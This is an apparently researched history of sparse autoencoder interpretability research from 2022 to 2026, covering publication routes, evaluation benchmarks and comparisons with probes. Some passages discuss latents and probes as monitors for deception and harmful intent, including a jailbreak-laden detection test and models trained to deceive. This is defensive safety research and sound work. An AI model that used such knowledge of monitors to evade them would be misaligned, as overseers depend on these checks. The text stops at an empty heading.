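The December 2022 forum post led to a preprint after nine months and to a conference paper, written mostly by other people, after more than a year. In 2024 several groups went from post to acceptance in a few months, and the people who wrote the post usually wrote the paper too. Anthropic kept publishing on its own site, and critics argued more openly about what readers lose when a lab skips peer review.

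### Dates and delays

Work from 2024 included DeepMind's Gated autoencoders and OpenAI's scaling study. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, used transcoders to trace computations through MLP layers. Bussmann (2024), in *BatchTopK*, changed the TopK rule so that the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, described latents that do not activate on some of the inputs they seem to represent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, also from 2024, presented dictionaries nested inside one another.

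| Work | First public version | Preprint | Acceptance | Delay from first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated autoencoders | Preprint | April 2024 | NeurIPS, 25 September 2024 | About 5 months |
| Transcoders | Forum post, 30 April 2024 | 17 June 2024 | NeurIPS, 25 September 2024 | 148 days |
| OpenAI's scaling study | Preprint | June 2024 | ICLR, 22 January 2025 | About 7 months |
| BatchTopK | Forum post, 20 July 2024 | 9 December 2024 | NeurIPS workshop, 9 October 2024 | 81 days |
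| Feature absorption | Preprint, with a forum summary | September 2024 | NeurIPS, 18 September 2025 | About 12 months |
| Matryoshka autoencoders | Forum post, late 2024 | 21 March 2025 | ICML poster, 15 July 2025 | At least 6 months |

Most of the acceptance dates are the days organisers planned to notify authors, as listed, for example, in the NeurIPS *Call For Papers* and the ICLR *Call for Papers*. The Matryoshka paper's date is that of the poster session at ICML, another large machine learning conference.

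Three of the six studies appeared first on a forum. All three came out of MATS, the training programme where Cunningham had made his comparison in July 2023, and Neel Nanda supervised them. Posting first may therefore have been Nanda's habit as much as the field's. The two company studies first appeared as preprints, though Gao and colleagues also shared theirs on the Alignment Forum and answered questions there.

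Forum posts served different purposes. Dunefsky and colleagues published their post on transcoders 22 days before the NeurIPS full-paper deadline of 22 May 2024, so they had probably already done much of the work for the paper, and the post was more like an advance notice. The BatchTopK post was closer to the old kind of interim report. Its readers had the method and the code 142 days before the preprint, which came out two months after the workshop's decision.

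Noa Nabeshima posted the idea of Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, under that name, a week before Bussmann's group did. Bussmann's group wrote that the two projects were independent and called them "a natural replication in both directions". Nabeshima replied under their post with notes on what had and hadn't worked, and suggested comparing notes further. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, ICML 2025) lists both of them as authors. The groups of 2023 had also exchanged comments, but they published separately and left readers to work out who had done what.

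The table includes only work that reached a conference, so it makes forum posts look more likely to become conference papers than they are. Many never do, and nobody has to record why.

### BatchTopK as a post and as a paper

Bussmann's post on BatchTopK opens with a warning that the group had tried the method on a "single sweep", meaning one planned set of training runs, and that the result "might definitely be a fluke". On one layer of GPT-2 small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and did less damage to the model's predictions. DeepMind had published JumpReLU on the day the post was written, so the group left comparing BatchTopK with it for later. They did not plan to take the work much further and shared their training code so that others could check it.

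The workshop paper *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) added a second language model, Gemma 2 2B, and a comparison with JumpReLU that the earlier report lacked. At every sparsity tested on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma, it again reconstructed activations more accurately, but it did less damage to predictions only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents per token. JumpReLU did less damage with 32 or 64. The abstract fairly describes BatchTopK's performance as comparable to JumpReLU's.

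The paper omits the post's warning about a fluke, and adding a second model only partly justifies the omission. The GPT-2 experiments use the same layer, dictionary sizes and amount of training data as those in the post, so they are probably the same sweep. The experiments on Gemma, the second model, cover one layer and one dictionary size. The claim that BatchTopK "consistently" outperforms TopK is therefore based on one layer in each of two models.

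The group also dropped a smaller hedge in the paper. In the post, they suspected that the tokens that activated very few latents were the markers that begin each text, because these tokens made up about one in 128 and each text was 128 tokens long. In the paper, they state this without the hedge and describe no further check. The paper also leaves out a useful experiment, in which an autoencoder trained with one rule performed badly when run with the other. This suggests that BatchTopK helps by changing what the autoencoder learns, and not just by picking better latents afterwards.

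Neither version tests whether people can interpret the latents, but the workshop still accepted the paper. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda acknowledge the missing test in the paper and expect BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK ones because the designs are so similar.

### Feature absorption and its cause

The absorption paper changed more. In one of DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries, a latent is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A latent for "short" is active there instead, and it also carries information about the first letter. In the forum summary, also titled *A is for Absorption*, the group said they had studied only one language model, one autoencoder design and one task. They thought the problem was due "in part" to training for sparsity when people want an interpretable decomposition.

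A reader asked how the latent for words starting with S could avoid responding to one particular word. Joseph Bloom, who supervised the project, replied that he didn't know, but his best guess was that separate encoder and decoder weights make it possible. The encoder can detect "starts with S, but isn't one of these words" while the decoder still writes the plain S direction. Others in the discussion hoped to test such ideas on toy data.

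The version accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 includes that test. Chanin and colleagues created four perpendicular features, each with strength 1. One, the parent, was present in 25% of inputs, and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features, the child, could occur only with the parent, the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed in a direction that combined both features, as Bloom had guessed.

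The L1 penalty favours absorption. With one latent per feature, the parent and child together add an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 per input. If the child's latent covers both features, the penalty on the 5% of inputs that contain both is √2 instead of 2. The parent's latent is then needed for only 20% of inputs, and the average penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27. The reconstruction is perfect either way. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of setup. They also trained their own autoencoders on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and found absorption in every dictionary they tested.

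*A Is for Absorption* made a stronger claim as its evidence grew. The 2024 workshop version described absorption as a fundamental problem "related to" rewarding sparsity when features occur together. The final abstract states that training for sparsity causes absorption "whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy". The toy data and the proof support the causal claim well, but "whenever" is less secure because the experiments on language models still concentrate on first letters. A forum reader had worried early on that spelling might be an odd special case, and the reply was that nouns should behave the same way but that someone would have to check.

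In both cases the added experiments answered questions left open on the forum. Bussmann's group had listed the JumpReLU comparison as future work, and readers and authors had both wanted toy models of absorption. It is hard to tell how much the referees contributed to these changes, or to those in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the NeurIPS paper. For the forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues had read 30 transcoder latents, knowing they came from a transcoder, and found a pattern in all but one. For the paper, they mixed 50 transcoder latents with 50 from an ordinary autoencoder and rated them without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the others interpretable, too small a difference to favour either. They also added two larger Pythia models and acknowledged that they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

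### Anthropic's monthly notes

Anthropic's interpretability team continued to post long articles and short notes on its own site. It describes the notes as a mix of early work it expects to publish properly and minor points it is unlikely to write up. In the August 2024 edition of the notes, the team again asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* includes the same request, although it has its own page on the company's main website.

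The August notes include a test of other people's designs, which conferences rarely print. Anthropic compared six kinds of autoencoder, including several from outside, each with about 260,000 latents, to find out whether the new designs were more interpretable or just better at lowering L0. For one measure, Claude wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single concept, such as sarcasm. The team found latents that were active on only one sentence of a pair, then asked Claude to identify that sentence using examples of text that usually activated the latent. The new designs beat the ordinary autoencoder, but the differences among them were too small to mean much.

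This was welcome evidence from a team with no stake in most of the designs. But Anthropic already believed that a lower loss meant better latents, so it chose measures that improved as an ordinary autoencoder's loss went down. Such measures are unlikely to reveal cases where that belief is wrong.

In the other, the team only partly reproduced an outside method that inserts a latent's direction into a prompt such as "The meaning of the word X is" and has the model explain it. This worked for simple concepts like "big". For a latent active on "Jordan" in texts about Michael Jordan, the model wrote only that "he is the greatest of all time". Claude 3 Sonnet described a latent for spreadsheets as a thin, flat piece of material. The method worked less often on larger models.

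The notes also help explain why Anthropic rejected the tanh penalty in May 2024 and later returned to it. The penalty had made latents less interpretable, but in August the team reported that this problem had gone away, probably because of other changes to training, which it had not tested individually. Readers have to piece together several notes to follow such a decision, and none of the notes went through outside review.

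Other researchers cite the notes like any other publication. Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea of transcoders partly to an Anthropic note that used a different name for them, and thank Joshua Batson of Anthropic for the conversation that led them to it. That informal suggestion led to a forum post and, within the year, a NeurIPS paper.

### Casper's criticism

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. After *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared later that month, he reported in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) that three had come true, the same three he had thought more likely than not. He still called the paper a disappointment and gave it a score of −0.74. The score is the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of the probabilities he had given all ten, so he had expected about 3.7 to come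 true.

Casper called the experiments brilliant and objected mainly to how Anthropic presented them. He thought the company relied on hand-picked examples and had not shown that its method could compete with others on a practical task. He also thought that sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" went beyond the evidence. The paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, above all a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the strongest examples of a direction in the language model BERT could suggest one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Casper wrote that peer review normally limits such problems, and that Anthropic does not take part in it. He had begun to wonder whether the research served partly as "safety washing".

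Several readers defended the company. Casper had linked its publicity to letters to the UK parliament and the US president in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the problem of understanding AI models had been solved. The readers blamed the investors, pointing out that Chris Olah and the paper had both been clear about how much remained to be done. Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair", but thought researchers should still word their claims so that others can't easily misuse them.

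Another reader argued that it mattered a great deal whether the method worked on a large model at all, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but couldn't test a model that large. A third asked whether changing Claude's behaviour through its latents didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had chosen which changes to make after seeing which latents it had, and had not compared the results with fine-tuning or other ways of changing a model. This seems right, because such a demonstration shows that a latent has an effect, but not that anyone should prefer the method.

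It is less clear whether referees would have fixed these problems. They might well have asked for the baselines, since nearly all the conference papers from this period have some. Referees are a weaker safeguard against illusions. In their NeurIPS paper, Dunefsky and colleagues cited the 2021 study when they described judging latents by their strongest examples as imperfect but reasonable, and they then used that method.

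Outside readers also did some of a referee's work without being asked. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a member of the team behind the Pythia paper examined the Golden Gate Bridge latent across its full range of activations. By Anthropic's own scoring, the text was usually irrelevant to the bridge when the latent was active. Only the strongest activations, which the reviewer estimated from a graph at under 10%, fitted the name. An alarm based on such a latent would either go off constantly or need a high threshold and miss real cases.

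The reviewer also took 22 safety-related latents from the dictionary of 1 million, looked for counterparts among those listed for the dictionary of 34 million, and found them for only seven. The reviewer matched short descriptions by eye, so this may be an undercount, but it is a fair reason to doubt that a larger dictionary will contain a particular latent someone needs.

A third objection challenged Anthropic's conclusion that neurons and latents had little in common. Anthropic had reported that for 82% of latents, no neuron's activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's. The reviewer found 0.3 surprisingly high. Over 100,000 tokens, correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of about 0.003, and the largest of 240,000 such correlations should be only about 0.015. Both points can hold, since a latent can be related to a neuron without matching it.

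These comments are as detailed as a good referee's report, and anyone can read them. But they came after the publicity, and Anthropic did not have to answer them before publishing. The reviewer also had only the figures and examples that Anthropic had released, whereas Nanda had been able to repeat the 2023 study with a small model of his own. DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope that summer addressed this lack of access better than any comment thread, and within weeks Chanin and colleagues had used it to find absorption.

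### From the forums into the labs

By August 2024 it had become hard to separate forum researchers from lab researchers. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the Pythia preprint, co-wrote both of the Anthropic notes on measuring interpretability, a year after commenting on the draft of *Towards Monosemanticity* as an outsider. Nanda worked at DeepMind while supervising the forum posts from MATS. Such moves bring people who know the outside work well into the labs, and probably helped to persuade Anthropic to test other teams' designs, but they also leave fewer experienced critics outside the labs.

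Other forum researchers moved towards publishing at conferences instead. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists four publications by Bussmann in 2024 and 2025: two at NeurIPS workshops, one at ICLR and one at ICML. Lee Sharkey, who led the December 2022 post, co-authored the ICLR paper.

Researchers still credited forum posts as first publications for at least part of this period. In May 2025, Peter and Søgaard's *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* credited Matryoshka autoencoders separately to Bussmann's group and to Nabeshima, with the date 2024, although Bussmann's group and Nabeshima had released a joint preprint two months earlier. There is less evidence that new results still reach forums first. The latest example in the table is from late 2024, but a post from 2026 would hardly have had time to become a conference paper. Many later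 results appeared as preprints or, like Anthropic's switch to JumpReLU, on a company's own site.

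## Known answers and simpler methods as tests, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 autoencoders reconstructed activations much better than in 2022, but this did not show that they had found what a model represents, or that they were useful. Researchers began to use two stricter tests. One was to check whether the dictionary contained something they already knew a model represents, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. The other was to compare the autoencoder with the simplest method for a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests. Autoencoders partly passed the tests with known answers. They did worse than simple methods in most comparisons, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on them a lower priority.

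### Board positions in Othello and chess

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, but its activations encode the state of nearly every square on the board. Researchers first extracted the board state with nonlinear classifiers and later found that linear probes, which are simpler, also worked. A linear probe is trained on labelled activations to learn one direction per class, and it predicts the class from how far an activation points along each direction.

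In March 2024 Robert Huben, a co-author of the Pythia paper, tested an autoencoder against the known state of an Othello board. He trained his own OthelloGPT, and then probes for whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's, which makes 192 possible states. He counted a probe or latent as accurate if its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was above 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5). Probes passed for 180 of the 192 states, all except those of the four central squares. An autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the same layer had accurate latents for only 9 of the 180. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is easier to work out from the list of moves than whose piece is on it, because pieces change sides during the game.

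Readers suggested an earlier layer and separate encoder and decoder weights, and these changes raised the count to 33. The model itself was also in some doubt because it predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT. But a group that Neel Nanda was supervising at MATS had already tried the original model with several dictionary sizes and penalties. They commented that their results were extremely similar and they no longer saw a need to write them up.

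The main objection was that researchers can't choose which concepts a model uses. An L1 penalty also favours latents for combinations of squares over latents for single squares, and Huben had found one that was active when five squares in a row were all white. He replied that this was the problem, since an autoencoder can find plenty of interpretable latents and still miss a description of the board that the model contains and people understand. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* he called features named in advance "called-shot" features. Anthropic had measured how often a latent's concept is present when the latent is active, but Huben wanted to know how likely an important concept is to have a latent at all.

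Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of check into two scores in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two models, the original OthelloGPT and a chess model of the same design trained on 16 million human games. Each property to find was a particular piece on a particular square, which gave 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello.

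Both scores use F1, which combines precision P (the share of a latent's detections that are correct) and recall R (the share of cases that it detects):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Coverage takes the best single latent for each property and averages their F1 scores. Board reconstruction selects, for each property, all latents with a precision of at least 95%. It then predicts the property whenever any of these latents is active, and scores the predicted board.

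Suppose that ten latents each detect a different tenth of the boards with a knight on f3, and never make a mistake. Each has a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of only 0.18, so coverage is low for this property. Together they detect every such knight, so reconstruction is perfect. The actual results in Othello had some of this pattern:

| | Autoencoder, model with random weights | Autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
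|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage in Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction in chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction in Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

So Huben and his critics were both largely right. Single latents are often poor detectors of single squares, but together the latents contain most of the information about the board. The comparison with Huben's count isn't exact, because these dictionaries were four or eight times larger and the scores left out empty squares, the only ones his first autoencoder had detected. The low scores for the random model show that the latents depended on what the trained model had learned. Karvonen and colleagues took the remaining gap between the autoencoders and the probes as a sign that autoencoders miss some of the information in the activations.

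They also found that doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved both scores, although the usual curves of L0 and loss recovered showed no difference.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), another study of OthelloGPT, is more favourable to autoencoders. It concludes that they give more robust insight into how features combine, while probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. This doesn't contradict the table, since a probe can only find what someone has labelled.

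### Supervised dictionaries for a sentence task

Ordinary text has no board state to check latents against, but researchers had worked out in detail how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Cunningham and colleagues had compared latents with PCA on this task in 2023. Three facts about the sentence determine the answer: which name appears once (Mary), which appears twice (John), and which comes first.

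Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used these facts to build a dictionary by hand. The direction for Mary as the answer is

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

They computed directions for the repeated name and the order in the same way, and described each activation as the overall average plus three directions. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted u(Mary) and added u(Anna). More than 80% of the time, such edits had the same effect as using activations from a sentence with the other value. This figure excludes edits to the repeated name, where doing nothing often gave the right result anyway. These directions were a much harder comparison than PCA because they showed that a good sparse dictionary for the task exists.

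Makelov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the same parts of the model. For each sentence, a search picked the latents whose removal or addition would bring the activation closest to the desired one, regardless of what those latents meant. With autoencoders trained only on sentences of this type, the edits could change the order and, to a small extent, the answer, but they took more latents than the single swap in the handmade dictionary. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more changes for any clear effect, and some edits removed nearly everything the autoencoder had represented. These autoencoders did about as well as ones trained on the task with random, frozen directions.

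Results for interpretability were better. Many latents matched simple descriptions in terms of the three facts, and keeping only the latents with good descriptions often preserved much of the model's performance. But a latent can be easy to describe without being useful for controlling the model. Makelov and colleagues warned that they had not thoroughly tuned their autoencoders, which all used the older L1 design.

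The researchers identified two failures. In one attention head, the answer and the repeated name affect the output about equally, yet the autoencoders found many latents for individual answers and few for repeated names. The answer directions were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, more latents for repeated names appeared. They called this failure occlusion. It makes sense given the loss, because a longer direction contributes more to the squared error whether or not the model relies on it more. The other failure was over-splitting, in which the autoencoders divided a property with two values, such as the order of the names, among many latents with no clear meaning.

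A supervised dictionary requires someone to have worked out the task first, and few tasks have been studied in such detail. It also favours the concepts the researchers had in mind. Makelov and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by letting the search use any latents, so wrong labels can't explain the poor editing results.

### First letters as an answer key

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. In this failure, a latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because the latent for "short" has taken over its role. In the dictionary they examined most closely, the latent for S had an F1 of 0.81.

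To test whether the "short" latent carried the missing information, they compared its direction with that of a probe for S. The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on its word as the main latent was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing everything in it except the S component had no significant effect.

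They then defined an absorption rate as the share of words, among those whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, that meet two conditions. The word activates none of the main latents for its first letter, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, accounts for most of the effect on the answer. This rate probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share its role. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the information to another token.

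Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. No latent-based detector matched the probes. Latents in very sparse dictionaries tended to be usually right when active but to miss many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries caught more words but were wrong more often. Chanin and colleagues distinguish absorption from ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, which an analyst can easily find and combine. The exceptions in absorption are arbitrary, so an analyst who looks only at examples where a latent is active won't know that they exist. A deception latent with gaps like this would be an unreliable way to detect deception.

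### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put several such tests into one benchmark. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. All of them saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. There are eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction |
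| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to pick out texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents identify a concept such as a profession |
| Absorption | How often the latents for a first letter miss words that start with it |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while its people still speak French |
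| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents for gender makes a classifier of professions stop relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

Whether these scores are reliable is a separate question, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) takes up.

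The main finding was that better reconstruction did not reliably mean better results on other measures. The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, whose nested dictionaries Bussmann's group and Nabeshima had first described in forum posts. It did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on the usual comparison, which was how much of the loss each recovered, but at ordinary levels of sparsity it was the best design on five of the eight measures. On absorption and the removal of spurious correlations, hierarchical designs led by 30 to 40%.

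Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had more interpretable latents, but in every design except Matryoshka they generally got worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. If a large dictionary spreads gender over a hundred latents, removing twenty of them leaves most of the gender information in place. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to keep some general latents because its smaller dictionaries must also reconstruct the activation. In 2023 Anthropic had presented splitting as mostly a matter of resolution, but these results suggest it may also make concepts harder to isolate in practice.

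No level of sparsity was best on every measure. Sparser autoencoders were often easier to interpret, while less sparse ones had less absorption and did better on RAVEL. The researchers recommended 50 to 150 active latents per token as a compromise. The plain ReLU design did worst on loss recovered, but with 65,000 latents and more than 200 active per token, it was the best at identifying a concept from a single latent.

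These rankings come mostly from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a model that small represents professions and genders too weakly. SAEBench also ranks autoencoders mainly against one another. It acknowledges that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of its tasks, which it keeps for variety. On RAVEL, for instance, a supervised method reached 0.87, which SAEBench uses as a ceiling for what an autoencoder might achieve.

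### Probing with scarce or unreliable data

The case for using an autoencoder depends on how it compares with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, noted that the field had few such comparisons. They listed positive results, including removing bias from a classifier, finding undesirable features in a model that scores answers, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions. Each result came from a single example, and the baselines varied in quality.

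They chose probing, which means detecting a concept from a model's activations. An ordinary probe uses logistic regression on the whole activation. They instead trained the classifier on latents from a sparse autoencoder. With plenty of good data, they had little reason to expect an advantage, because the labels are enough to identify the relevant direction. Latents might help when there are few training examples, when many labels are wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data, because a classifier that can choose only among meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn a coincidental pattern in the data.

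On average across datasets, logistic regression did better than autoencoder probes in all of these conditions. Autoencoder probes did better on some individual datasets, mostly simple ones with a single highly relevant latent. A method that does better only occasionally can still be useful if one can tell when to use it, so the group tested ensembles that combine several kinds of probe. Adding autoencoder probes brought no consistent gain over ensembles of the other methods alone.

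The group had posted more favourable results on a forum a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described a pattern in which an autoencoder looked promising, but its advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They added that "we really wanted SAEs to win". In one example, the relevant information was spread over many tokens. Taking each latent's highest value over the text beat an ordinary probe on the last token, but did not systematically beat a probe with its own attention mechanism, which could also use all the tokens.

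This is a good reason to distrust small wins over weak baselines, including some from 2023. It is a weaker argument against autoencoders in general, because probing tasks have labels, and supervised methods work best when labels exist. Kantamneni and colleagues said they could not rule out other uses.

### AxBench and steering

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had made steering the best-known use of latents, but Stephen Casper had complained that Anthropic did not compare this method with other ways of changing a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using autoencoders from Gemma Scope.

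AxBench took 500 concepts for each layer from the written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Supervised methods learned each concept from 72 responses that GPT-4o mini wrote to express it and 72 ordinary responses that Gemma wrote without it. At the quoted price of under $0.00006 per generated example, the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent, so saving money on labels is no longer a strong reason to prefer unsupervised methods.

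The simplest supervised method, difference in means, needs no training:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The dot product of an activation with w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model. Makelov and colleagues used almost the same calculation in their handmade dictionary.

The detection test included difficult negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ten general instructions per concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so 2, 2 and 1 points give 1.5, but a 0 on any criterion makes the final score 0. A model that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores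 0. Half the instructions served to choose the steering strength, and the other half to measure the result.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. Autoencoders did worse than difference in means on both tests and were not competitive on either. Wu and colleagues also introduced a supervised method that learns one direction for both steering and detection, and it was competitive on both tests.

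The design may have put autoencoders at a disadvantage. Descriptions of latents usually come from the text that activates them, which may not match what the latents make the model write when used for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this possibility in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a "partial rebuttal". When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that AxBench uses as a reference. So a good part of the earlier failure was probably due to how people chose and described latents, not to the directions themselves.

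But the rebuttal answers only part of the criticism. If someone needs labelled data to find the right latent, they could use the same data to compute a direction without an autoencoder. Coming close to LoRA also doesn't mean beating a prompt, which did better than fine-tuning in the original comparison. Still, a prompt is not a full substitute, because users can often get around it with a jailbreak and it gives no insight into the model.

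### DeepMind's change of priority

In March 2025 Lewis Smith (not Logan Smith of the Pythia paper), Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results that they did not consider suitable for a paper. The team had developed Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders and released Gemma Scope. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the method should already make something new possible.

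Their task was to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted to do harm, including when the request contained a jailbreak. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. The test examples used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The examples included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. The team expected ordinary probes to pick up accidental patterns in the training data and probes limited to a few latents to generalise better.

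The ordinary probe generalized better than the autoencoder latents. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on the new data. A single latent could not fit the training examples well. About 20 latents together were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Some of the information was missing from the autoencoder's reconstructions altogether. The team also trained ordinary probes on these reconstructions, so the probes could use every latent at once. For the original Gemma Scope autoencoder, this lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on new data.

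Smith and colleagues were unsure how to explain the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. Or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. They suspected that both explanations were partly right, and said they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform best.

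They also criticised the common practice of measuring interpretability by averaging the scores of randomly chosen latents, because it gives a latent that is active on a tenth of all tokens the same weight as one that is hardly ever active. There are few such frequent latents, so they barely affect the average, although several of them may be active on any given token. The team recommended weighting each latent by its frequency. They also added a penalty that grows with the square of the frequency, which removed most of the frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

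The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority "for the moment". Besides their own experiment, they cited the probing study, AxBench, a study of unlearning, and work by Apollo Research in which ordinary probes had detected deceptive behaviour better than autoencoders. They argued that convincing successes should be easier to find if autoencoders were a large advance. They thought the field had probably invested too much in them, and had similar doubts about related methods such as transcoders. They planned to work instead on comparing models with one another, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

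Several of these studies shared authors. Nanda, who led much of the open work on autoencoders, co-wrote the supervised-dictionary study, SAEBench and the DeepMind post, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the unlearning study. The negative results are therefore not fully independent, but they came largely from people who knew the method well and had reasons to want it to succeed.

One earlier study, Anthropic's test of latents as classifiers for misuse of biology, did find a slight advantage for autoencoders when it took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. DeepMind tried the same method and saw little benefit, perhaps because Gemma already collects the evidence of harmful intent at the end of the user's message.

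### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Detecting harmful intent and steering towards a named concept both start from something a person has already thought of. Defenders of autoencoders reply that their real use is finding what nobody thought to look for. A probe can't do this because someone has to choose the labels first. For example, the concepts on which supervised methods did so well in AxBench came from descriptions of autoencoder latents.

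In DeepMind's project, the team searched an early version of their data for latents that separated harmful from harmless requests. One of the best responded to question marks, which distinguished the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with ordinary probes alone, except by reading the data. The correction also helped those probes, which could otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the final scores understate what the autoencoder contributed.

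Kantamneni and colleagues reported a similar case with CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent judged grammar about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, many of which were wrong. Their search for strong baselines also weakened this argument for sparse autoencoders, because they could find flaws in datasets by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring examples. But the probe needs labels to train on, so this method doesn't help someone who has no idea why a model is behaving strangely.

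Smith and colleagues remained fairly optimistic about using autoencoders in that situation. They were most interested in exploring unexplained failures, and also saw promise in auditing models and generating hypotheses about collections of text. A team studying a dataset can use an autoencoder built for a different model from the one it cares about. For example, it could examine its training data with Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, and then train a larger model for which no autoencoder exists.

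Discovery is harder to score than detection because researchers can measure a probe's error rate but have no agreed way to count the unexpected findings an analyst would have missed without a sparse autoencoder. Most examples of discovery so far are single cases, as were most of the positive results on steering and classification before researchers compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

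Google continued to release autoencoders after its interpretability team changed its priorities. Gemma Scope 2, released later in 2025, also includes transcoders, about which the team had expressed similar doubts. Google said the release was meant to help AI safety researchers understand complex behaviour in language models.

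## Random baselines and checks on the benchmarks, 2025 to 2026

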